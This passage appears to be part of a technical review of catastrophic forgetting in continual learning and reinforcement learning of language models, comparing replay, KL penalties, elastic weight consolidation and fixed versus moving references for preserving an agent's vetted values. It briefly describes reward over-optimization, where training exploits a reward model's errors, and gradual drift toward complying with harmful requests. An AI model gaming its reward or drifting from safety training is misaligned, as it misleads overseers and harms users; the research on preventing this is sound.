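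The chosen pictures reduced forgetting more than random ones did, which supports the view that a penalty works best on inputs similar to the old ones. The random pictures helped by making the network less confident about pictures that fit none of its categories. Even the best mixture did much worse than training with all the old data, which gave 77.6% accuracy and 3.1 points of forgetting. Every version in the table also stored 2,000 labelled pictures from earlier rounds, so the outside data supplemented replay.

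This approach uses little permanent storage, because the developer can discard the outside set after each round and sample a new one. If the collection is public, the developer also avoids keeping users' data. A developer could adapt the approach to an AI agent by searching a large collection of prompts for ones that the reference model refuses. But a search based on confidence would mostly find blatant cases, and borderline requests might need a separate search.

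### Generated inputs with soft targets

A developer can also train a second network to generate inputs that resemble the old ones. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) pairs this generator with a "solver" that performs the tasks, and updates both for each new task.

1. The developer keeps a copy of the solver and the generator from the previous task.
2. The old generator produces inputs resembling those of all earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them.
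3. The new solver trains on a mixture of real new examples and these generated ones.
4. The new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs, so that it can imitate both the earlier tasks and the latest one.

In the original method, the solver's most likely label is the target. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018) also tests a version that uses the solver's probabilities for all the labels as targets, known as soft targets. This turns the method into an output penalty measured on generated inputs. On ten tasks with shuffled pixels, when the network had to identify both the digit and the shuffle, accuracy was 92.2% with single labels and 96.4% with soft targets. On split digits, the difference was much smaller (91.2% with single labels and 91.8% with soft targets).

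Their comparison with Learning without Forgetting also isolates the effect of the inputs unusually well, because both methods used the same soft targets and the same balance between old and new losses. The choice of inputs therefore accounts for nearly all of the 68-point gap between the two methods when the network had to name the digit.

The generator slows training. Van de Ven and Tolias substantially shortened training by building the generator into the main network through backward connections, and this version scored 92.6% on the same test. The method stores no raw data, although a generator can sometimes reproduce its training examples. Handwritten digits are very easy to generate, so these scores may be a poor guide to performance on more complex inputs.

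Each generator after the first learns about old tasks only from the previous generator's output, so if one fails to produce some rare kind of input, all its successors will probably lack it too. A language model doesn't need a separate generator because it can write prompts itself, but it would tend to write common prompts far more often than rare ones.

### Stored inputs with recorded logits

Dark Experience Replay keeps a small sample of real inputs together with the network's outputs on them. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for a continuous stream of data with no marked boundaries between tasks.

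1. Take a batch of new examples and compute the usual loss.
2. Draw a batch from the memory. Each item consists of an old input x′ and the logits z′ that the network gave for it when it entered the memory.
3. Compute the network's current logits h(x′) for those inputs, and add α‖z′ − h(x′)‖² to the loss, where α is the penalty strength.
4. Update the parameters.
5. Offer the new examples and their logits to the memory by reservoir sampling. While there is room, the memory accepts everything. Once it holds its maximum of M items, the nth example from the stream enters with probability M/n and replaces a random item.

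The last step gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory, even if the length of the stream isn't known in advance.

Buzzega and colleagues compare logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. Comparing logits also avoids a weakness of elastic weight consolidation on confident behaviour, where the Fisher approximation shrinks towards zero. The penalty on logits for losing a behaviour instead grows with the model's original confidence. If training reduces the probability that a model answers yes from 99% to 50%, the squared change in its logit is 21. If the probability falls to 50% from 99.99%, the squared change is 85.

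In the main test, a network learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 two at a time and had to choose among all ten. Learning without Forgetting scored 19.6%, the same as training without protection against forgetting, and joint training scored 92.2%. The table gives the accuracy of three replay methods in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The method in the last column also includes the correct labels of stored pictures in the loss, in case the network recorded poor logits just after a sudden change in the data.

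| Stored pictures | Plain replay | Dark Experience Replay | Dark Experience Replay with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |

Recorded logits helped most when the memory was small, since each one carries more information than a label, but they could not make up for poor coverage. Tiny ImageNet has 200 categories, so a memory of 200 pictures holds about one per category. Dark Experience Replay scored 11.9% with that memory, compared with 36.7% with 5,120 pictures and 60.0% for joint training.

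The method uses recorded logits instead of a frozen reference model. The logits come from many points in training, so some may record behaviour that had already drifted. A developer who wanted to anchor an agent to a single vetted model could record all the logits from that model, but this change would need testing. A similar method that recorded outputs only at the end of each task reached just 30.9% with 200 pictures, although it also differed in other ways.

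Storing the logits adds only ten numbers for a picture with ten possible labels. But a single thousand-token response from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would add 100 million, so it may be more practical to keep the reference model and run it again. Privacy is a more serious problem, because the most representative inputs for a deployed agent are its users' real requests, which may contain medical, financial or other confidential details that the developer has no right to keep.

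### Choosing the situations that matter

Reservoir sampling reproduces the frequencies in the stream, so situations that are rare in the stream are also rare in the memory. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the stream, a memory of 200 randomly sampled items has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. A developer needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and about three million if the situation occurs once in a million requests. Even then, a single example would have very little weight in the average penalty.

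A developer who already knows about a situation can do much better by deliberately including it in the penalty's inputs. If it makes up 5% of them instead of 0.1%, the flip from 99% to 1% adds 0.225 nats to the average penalty instead of 0.0045. The prompts take fairly little work to produce because the reference model supplies the target responses, but someone still has to check those responses, or the penalty may preserve a fault. Developers who replay safety data likewise choose examples for their importance.

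No such list can include a danger that nobody has thought of, and how rarely an omission comes up in ordinary use is a poor guide to how much it matters. People who want a harmful response often try many versions of a request until one works. A gap that ordinary users would encounter once in a million requests can be exploited often once someone finds it and tells others.

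## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning of language models

The most familiar output penalty for language models is the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. Like Learning without Forgetting, this penalty compares the two models only on the new training inputs.

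### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to response y, and let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximize

J = E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, E is the average over the model's own responses, and β is the penalty strength. The divergence is D(updated‖reference), the direction that falls most heavily on newly gained habits.

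The best possible π has a simple formula, which follows in four steps.

1. Define π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z(x).
3. Put this expression for r into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving J = −β D(π‖π\*) + β ln Z(x).
4. The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π\*.

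The optimum is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

### A price rather than a limit

The penalty discourages departures from the reference model but does not rule any out. Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in 0.1% of its responses to a prompt, and the behaviour receives one unit more reward than anything else. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of the behaviour are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high, and its probability is about 96%. The divergence is 6.4 nats, so the penalty is 0.64 units of reward, less than the 0.96 that the behaviour adds.

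The table gives the behaviour's probability at the optimum for other penalty strengths and starting points, again with one unit of extra reward.

| β | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in a million | Starts at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.015% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% |

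A behaviour that starts at probability p reaches 50% once its extra reward is β ln[(1 − p)/p]. With β = 0.1, the extra reward needed is 0.69 if the behaviour starts at one in a thousand and 1.38 if it starts at one in a million, so making it a thousand times rarer in the reference model adds only 0.69. Only a probability of exactly zero would rule the behaviour out, and language models hardly ever assign a token zero probability. The protection also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

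A developer can make the KL penalty act more like a limit by adjusting β during training. According to Lambert, the first project to train language models on human preferences set a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. But the target was for the average divergence, which barely changes when the model changes a lot on only a few prompts.

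A model trained under a KL penalty also tends to increase its reward through the changes that add least to the penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The penalty is summed over all tokens, but the reward depends only on the few tokens of the final answer, so the optimum is to change mainly those tokens rather than the long reasoning before them. The total divergence can stay small even when the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.

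Some researchers have the opposite worry, that the penalty rises too steeply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, trained game-playing agents on a series of increasingly hard levels. A KL penalty towards a recent version of the agent improved learning, but they argue that a penalty that keeps growing with distance blocks changes that a new situation may require. They propose ½(1 − exp(−(ρ − 1)²)) instead, where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one. This penalty is 0.49 when the probability triples and can never exceed 0.5. It is sensible for an agent that needs to adopt new tactics, but it would be a poor choice for keeping values stable, because the pull back towards the reference model fades once the model has moved far away.

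### Why developers added the penalty and often dropped it

Developers originally added the penalty because they could not fully trust the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and its predictions are reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the ones the reward model can judge reliably. Without it, training can settle on a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward over-optimization. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists forgetting as another problem the penalty is meant to reduce.

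Developers of reasoning models often compute rewards with a program that checks a mathematical answer or tests a piece of code, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several projects that dropped the KL penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. It also cites growing evidence that models trained with these rewards lose diversity. They solve more problems on a single attempt, but given many attempts they sometimes solve fewer than the base model. A KL penalty should help preserve diversity, since it favours keeping the reference model's mix of correct answers. Yet *SAGE* (2026) describes other researchers who weakened or removed the penalty to increase diversity, and concludes that relaxing it does not solve the problem.

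The penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents that use software tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, removed it to speed up learning, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 include no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. These recipes instead limit how far the model moves from the copy that generated the current batch of responses. This stabilizes each step, but the copy is replaced throughout training, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model. A developer who wants reference anchoring would therefore have to add it.

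### RL's Razor

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning may keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and applied no KL penalty.

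They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but worsened old ones. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on other tasks.

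To find out why, they used a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognize digits and items of clothing, and then only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally good. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how well different measurements predicted forgetting, using R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for.

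| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| D(reference‖updated), on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(updated‖reference), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance, on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal features | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting far better than the Fisher-weighted distance that elastic weight consolidation penalizes, even though the Fisher values came from the old task. In the language models, D(reference‖updated) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which is surprisingly high for a measurement that uses no old inputs. Such a measurement would help a developer who cannot list everything a model should retain.

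Reinforcement learning produces a small divergence from the reference model because it reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question with A (wrong) 60% of the time, B (right) 30% and C (also right) 10%. If training removes A and keeps B and C in their original proportions, B rises to 75% and C to 25%, and D(updated‖reference) is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats. This is the smallest divergence any perfectly accurate model can have. If the model is instead trained on a supervised dataset in which every example uses C, it becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest divergence.

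Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers calculated which correct labels would require the least divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels made the small network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. What the model learns to output therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

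Divergence may track the loss of safe behaviour as well as the loss of skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings and found that scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence from the original model grew, though larger models lost less. But even if divergence predicts forgetting, penalizing divergence may not reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether adding a KL penalty would have reduced forgetting further, and they say they cannot explain why divergence on a new task should disturb old knowledge.

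### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average change in performance across a mathematics benchmark, two sets of safety prompts and the two tasks the model was not trained on. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in percentage points, with GRPO using a KL penalty of β = 0.05. A negative loss is an improvement.

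| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Without the penalty, GRPO reached about the same balance of gains and losses in every case except the Llama models trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues credit the protection of old abilities to on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model generates during training, rather than to the penalty.

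Experiments that varied the age of the training data support this. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing. This suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit from data that is only roughly up to date, which takes much less compute than generating new responses at every step.

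The models trained on the initial model's correct answers did not stay close to it, so their forgetting is consistent with *RL's Razor*, even though keeping a model's correct answers and discarding the rest should give the smallest divergence. On general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with 4 and 0.3 for GRPO. It had probably fitted the particular answers in a small sample instead of learning the distribution behind them.

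Across all models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and divergence on the new task. A straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, so their 0.71 is not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Mixing tasks may explain part of it. When the small Llama model learned to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning, its divergence was 61 and its scores on other tasks fell by 26.2 points. Its divergence was higher, at 71, when it learned number puzzles by GRPO, yet its other scores rose by 0.6 points. A developer who found a safe level of divergence for one kind of task could not assume that it was safe for another.

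Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation in which a model's behaviour is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve towards its target and left the old one almost unchanged. But when the target was further from the model's initial outputs on the new task, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

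*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar mixture that KL-regularized reinforcement learning hardly disturbs old behaviour if the old and new behaviours are very different. This is consistent with the simulation, which varied a different distance, the one between the model's early attempts at the new task and the target. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows theoretically, in a simple classifier, that correct example answers can still cause forgetting because supervised training also copies their style.

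### Five unfamiliar tasks in sequence

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* objects that earlier studies tested reinforcement learning on familiar tasks, which will make it look safer than it is if it forgets when the target is far from the initial model. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark from five recent datasets that combine pictures and text, covering medical images, route-finding on maps, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets on which the model initially scored poorly and gave the correct answers a low probability. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on the five datasets in turn and summarized the results with three averages.

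- Mean finetune accuracy averages the score on each task immediately after training on it. It measures learning.
- Mean final accuracy averages the scores on all five tasks at the end of the sequence.
- Mean task accuracy first averages each task's scores from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence, then averages over tasks. It shows how well performance held up along the way.

The difference between the first two measures forgetting. All figures in the table are percentages. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization, adds a weight penalty to GSPO.

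| Model and method | Mean finetune | Mean final | Mean task | Finetune minus final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 58.7 | 52.2 | 55.1 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 61.8 | 14.1 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 2.4 |
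| **2 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 22.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 48.8 | 42.3 | 45.0 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 56.3 | 14.8 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 65.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 11.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only hinders learning, but their own figures are more favorable to it. The penalty reduced the accuracy lost after training by four to five points on both models. On the larger model, it barely hindered learning, and final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. On the smaller one, it reduced learning by 7.1 points, and final accuracy fell by 2 points.

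The route-finding task shows how unreliable the penalty was. After training on it, the larger model scored 46.1% without the penalty and 53.9% with it. Training on the next task, geometry, reduced these scores to 11.0% and 46.5%, so the penalty prevented most of the damage. By the end of the sequence, the scores were 15.3% and 32.7%. The penalty mainly kept the smaller model from learning route-finding. That model scored 54.8% without the penalty but only 25.9% with it, and training on geometry reduced these scores to 27.8% and 7.9%.

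These uneven results fit Luo and colleagues' objection that the penalty compares the models on new prompts, which can replace old ones only when the two sets of prompts are similar. Geometry may resemble route-finding more closely for one model than for another.

### Continual Policy Optimization

Continual Policy Optimization aims to limit how much the model changes on old prompts without storing any of them. It starts from the same Fisher-weighted approximation as elastic weight consolidation. Calculating the Fisher values would require old prompts and extra computation, so Luo and colleagues instead use how far each parameter moved while the model learned the old task. They argue that reinforcement learning updates are built from the same gradients that define the Fisher information, so parameters with large Fisher values should also tend to move further.

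1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. Within each block of weights, find the parameters that moved furthest (the top 2.5% in the larger models and 10% in the smallest) and add them to a protected set.
3. While training on the next task, add a penalty of λ times the average absolute change in the protected parameters since the end of the previous task, with λ = 100.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after each task. Parameters never leave the protected set.

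On the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised mean final accuracy from 55.9% with GSPO alone to 67.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, from 55.6% to 67.5%. The 2-billion-parameter model gained only 3.9 points and still forgot a good deal.

The method needs both the right choice of parameters and the right form of penalty. Protecting a random set of the same size gave 56.2%. Protecting the right set with a squared penalty, the form used in elastic weight consolidation, gave 57.4%. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, so thousands of parameters can each drift a little. A penalty on absolute changes resists the first small step as strongly as any later one, and most protected parameters barely changed.

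The model also retained its older abilities better. On 11 outside benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% before training, 53.1% after GRPO and 64.3% after Continual Policy Optimization. Despite the higher average, its score on questions about everyday scenes dropped from 68.2% to 49.4%. None of the benchmarks tested refusals or other safety training. Over many updates, the growing set of protected parameters could also leave little room to learn. At 2.5% per task, it would cover every parameter after 40 tasks if the sets never overlapped, though they probably would overlap.

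### On-policy self-distillation

Rewards give a model little information, since a long response earns a single score. On-policy self-distillation instead provides a target for every token. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a copy of the model that is also given extra material, such as a worked solution, acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's probabilities for each token of its response towards the teacher's. Earlier work suggested that this method would share reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, because the model trains on its own responses.

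Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Denser ≠ Better* by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, and 65.7% on science, compared with 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9% on tool use. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the current model at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and scored near zero from then on.

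The example with three answers shows that on-policy data was not enough, because the teacher still determines what the model learns from its own responses. If the extra material happens to use answer C, the teacher will favour C, and the model will learn to drop B even though B is equally correct. The divergence is then 2.30 nats instead of the minimum of 0.92. Wang and colleagues prove that self-distillation always moves a model at least as far as the closest solution with the same success rate. The excess is the divergence between the teacher's target and that solution, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

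They also found that, after training on a single subject, forgetting depended on how similar other tasks were to that subject. Scores mostly improved on very similar tasks and on very different ones. The largest losses were on moderately similar tasks. For example, training on mathematics lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. A plausible reason is that such tasks depend on many of the same parameters but require different outputs from them. If this pattern holds more widely, requests that partly resemble an agent's new work would need the closest monitoring.

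### Which findings conflict

Every one of these comparisons is consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Even on Luo and colleagues' benchmark, GRPO without a penalty forgot about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, although the supervised models trained on bare answers while the reinforcement learning models wrote out their reasoning. Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the explicit KL penalty for the reduced forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues' paper, *RL's Razor*, used no such penalty in its reinforcement learning runs.

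The amount of forgetting differs between the studies, from almost none to more than ten points, and the distance of the new tasks is a likely reason. Shenfeld and Chen used subjects that the models already handled fairly well, and Chen's simulation predicts more forgetting for distant targets. The number of updates cannot be the whole explanation, since the larger model lost 35 points on route-finding after training on geometry alone. But that model had learned route-finding only one task earlier, whereas the other two studies tested abilities from the original training. Recently learned skills may be more fragile, and the same model lost only 6.4 points on the outside benchmarks over all five tasks.

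Studies disagree about how well divergence on new prompts predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and Chen both measured KL divergence in the same direction, on the new task, in models of similar size, so the distance between tasks does not obviously explain their different results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) partly supports Chen's results. It reports that divergence in the outputs does not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, than supervised fine-tuning did.

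Wang's results contradict the claim that on-policy data is enough to prevent forgetting, but not Chen's evidence that it helps. Training on the model's own responses preserved old abilities when it reinforced the correct ones, but not when a teacher supervised every token. *RL's Razor* can accommodate both results because it attributes forgetting to how far the model moves from its starting point.

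It is still unclear how much an explicit penalty helps. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit, but in most of their settings GRPO caused almost no forgetting to prevent. The one exception, Llama on instructions, was also where GRPO forgot most. In Elcock and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning disturbed the model's alignment, a KL penalty roughly halved the drift. None of these studies ran the most informative test, which would be Luo and colleagues' sequence with the KL penalty computed on old prompts.

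## Fixed and moving references over many updates

An agent that learns for months goes through many updates, and its developer has to decide which earlier model each update should stay close to. A fixed reference is the vetted model, used for every update. A moving reference is the model produced by the previous update. The first update starts from the vetted model, so the choice makes no difference then, but it can matter a great deal after many updates.

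### How small changes add up

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, as in the second-order formula behind elastic weight consolidation. Suppose a model goes through 100 updates, and each makes it diverge from its previous version by 0.00001 nats. If all the updates push in the same direction, the total distance is 100 times that of one update, so the divergence from the vetted model is 10,000 times as large, or 0.1 nats. If their directions are unrelated, the steps partly cancel and the total distance is only about ten times that of one update, so the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

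Real updates probably fall between entirely random and entirely consistent, and even a weak common direction eventually accounts for most of the divergence. Suppose each step has a consistent component a tenth as long as the whole step, and the rest is random. The divergence is then about 0.002 nats after 100 updates and 0.11 after 1,000. If the steps were entirely random, it would be 0.01 after 1,000.

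Changes this small can add up to a serious one. If a model complies with some harmful request 1% of the time, an update of 0.00001 nats on that request would raise the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, which an ordinary test would miss. If every update were this size and raised the rate, it would reach about 10% after 100 updates and 88% after 500. At Cursor's pace, 500 updates would take four to six weeks.

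A limit on each update therefore does not limit the total. To guarantee that 100 updates together stay within 0.001 nats, a developer would have to cap each one at 0.0000001 nats, because they might all move the model in the same direction. A penalty against a fixed reference applies to the total divergence. After 99 steps in one direction, the next step adds about 0.002 nats to that total, about 200 times as much as the first step. With a moving reference, the penalty applies to the same 0.00001 nats at every step.

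In the network with a single parameter w, w = 1 is best for the old task and w = 3 for the new one, and the penalty strength is 9. The first update moves w to 1.2 with either kind of reference. With a fixed reference, w stays there however many more times the network trains on the new task. With a moving reference, each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 3, so w reaches 2.3 after ten updates and 2.8 after twenty. A stronger penalty with a moving reference therefore slows the loss of the old behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

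### How existing methods choose

Learning without Forgetting uses a moving reference, since Li and Hoiem re-record its targets from the latest network before each new task. This is hard to avoid, because the original network has no outputs for labels added later. But the new targets omit any behaviour the network has already lost. If each update kept 98% of the previous network's behaviour, about 36% of the original behaviour would remain after 50 updates.

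The original form of elastic weight consolidation, by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, adds a penalty after each task and keeps the earlier ones, so the solution to the first task remains an anchor however many tasks follow. Keeping the penalties separate requires storing a copy of the weights and the Fisher values for every task.

Online versions keep a single term. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, use this loss for task i:

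L(θ) = L_i(θ) + ½ Σ γF\*(θ − θ\*)².

Here θ\* holds the weights after the previous task, and F\* is a running total of Fisher values. After each task, the new total is γF\* plus the Fisher values for that task. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that all past tasks count equally when the decay factor γ is 1, and only the last one counts when γ is 0. Schwarz and colleagues' best setting on a sequence of 50 tasks was 0.95. At that value, a task's contribution halves about every 14 tasks, so the first task's Fisher values shrink to 8% of their original size by the fiftieth.

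The decay is deliberate, because a network of fixed size runs out of capacity. *NORACL* (2026) analyses a simplified network whose Fisher values accumulate without decay, and finds that the share of new-task information it can store falls as a power law in the number of tasks. Schwarz and colleagues argue that gradually forgetting old tasks makes room for new ones. This is sensible when the old tasks no longer matter, but an agent's vetted values would be among the oldest contributions, so they would fade first.

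### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2017) argues in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts the earliest tasks more than once. Training on task B already penalizes departures from the solution to task A, so the resulting weights reflect both tasks. A penalty centred on those weights therefore protects both A and B, and another centred on the solution to A protects A again. Huszár shows that a consistent Bayesian derivation leads to a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. The storage this penalty needs does not grow with the number of tasks.

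Suppose tasks A, B and C pull a single weight towards 0, 6 and 12, with equally curved losses. Joint training would give 6. Training on A first gives 0, and then training on B with a penalty that matches A's loss gives 3. For task C, Huszár's penalty is centred on 3 with twice the curvature of a single task's loss, and training ends at 6, the same as joint training. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 3 give 5, which is the result joint training would give if A's loss were weighted by 1.5 and B's by 0.5.

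Huszár adds that researchers may never notice the bias, because tuning the penalty strength for each task can offset it.

Several of Kirkpatrick's co-authors, including Pascanu and Hadsell, responded in *Progress & Compress*. They adopted the single penalty but doubted that Huszár's derivation would fully apply to real networks, since he had reported no experiments. Fisher values are accurate only near the weights where they were calculated, and recalculating them for every old task after each update is infeasible. Once the penalty's centre moves, no term holds the weights near the solutions to the oldest tasks, so Schwarz and colleagues expected the network to remember those tasks less well.

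They tested this on five shuffled-pixel tasks, using a small network with untuned settings to imitate a hard problem. Separate penalties kept accuracy on the first shuffle higher than a single penalty did. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per shuffle, separate penalties did better on all five. With 10,000 steps, keeping the weights close to their early values made it harder to retain the most recent shuffles. Under the single penalty, the network then retained the older shuffles poorly, though still better than with no penalty.

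On a longer sequence, the single penalty did at least as well. The network learned to recognize the characters of 50 alphabets in turn, then went through the whole sequence up to four more times. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all the alphabets.

| Method | Numbers stored (thousands) | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 217 | 26.2 | 60.7 |
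| Learning without Forgetting | 217 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, separate penalties | 11,100 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, single decaying penalty | 446 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| A separate network for each alphabet | 5,680 | 88.3 | – |

The two forms of elastic weight consolidation differ by about three points, which is no more than the results vary with the order of the alphabets. On split digits, *Three scenarios for continual learning* found the online form less than half a point ahead of the form with separate penalties, both when the network was told which pair of digits it was seeing and when it only had to say whether a digit was even or odd. Learning without Forgetting preserved the first alphabet very well for up to five tasks but struggled after that, as would be expected if losses compounded in a moving reference.

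These benchmarks count every task equally, which is reasonable for skills. But a developer who has vetted an agent's values wants those values to outweigh later tasks, however many there are, so the bias that Huszár criticizes could be useful. If the three-task example is extended with 97 more tasks that all pull towards 12, Huszár's penalty without decay moves the weight to 11.8, the average of all 100 targets, while separate penalties keep it at 5. The Bayesian derivation treats the vetted behaviour as evidence, which enough new evidence can override.

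### What a fixed reference costs

The main drawback of a fixed reference is that it contains nothing the agent learned later. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured how much this matters within single reinforcement-learning runs. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, drawing problems at random from the same set throughout, and the models forgot even though no new task was introduced.

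The cause is that the model's own responses determine its training data. A program marks each response right or wrong, and GRPO learns from a problem only if the sampled group contains both kinds. The problems the model learns from and the solutions it reinforces therefore change as the model changes. If the model stops producing a correct solution, training no longer reinforces it. To isolate this effect, the researchers collected successful responses from a run and trained fresh models on them with supervised learning. Presenting the responses in their original order caused more forgetting than shuffling them in all six combinations of model and subject.

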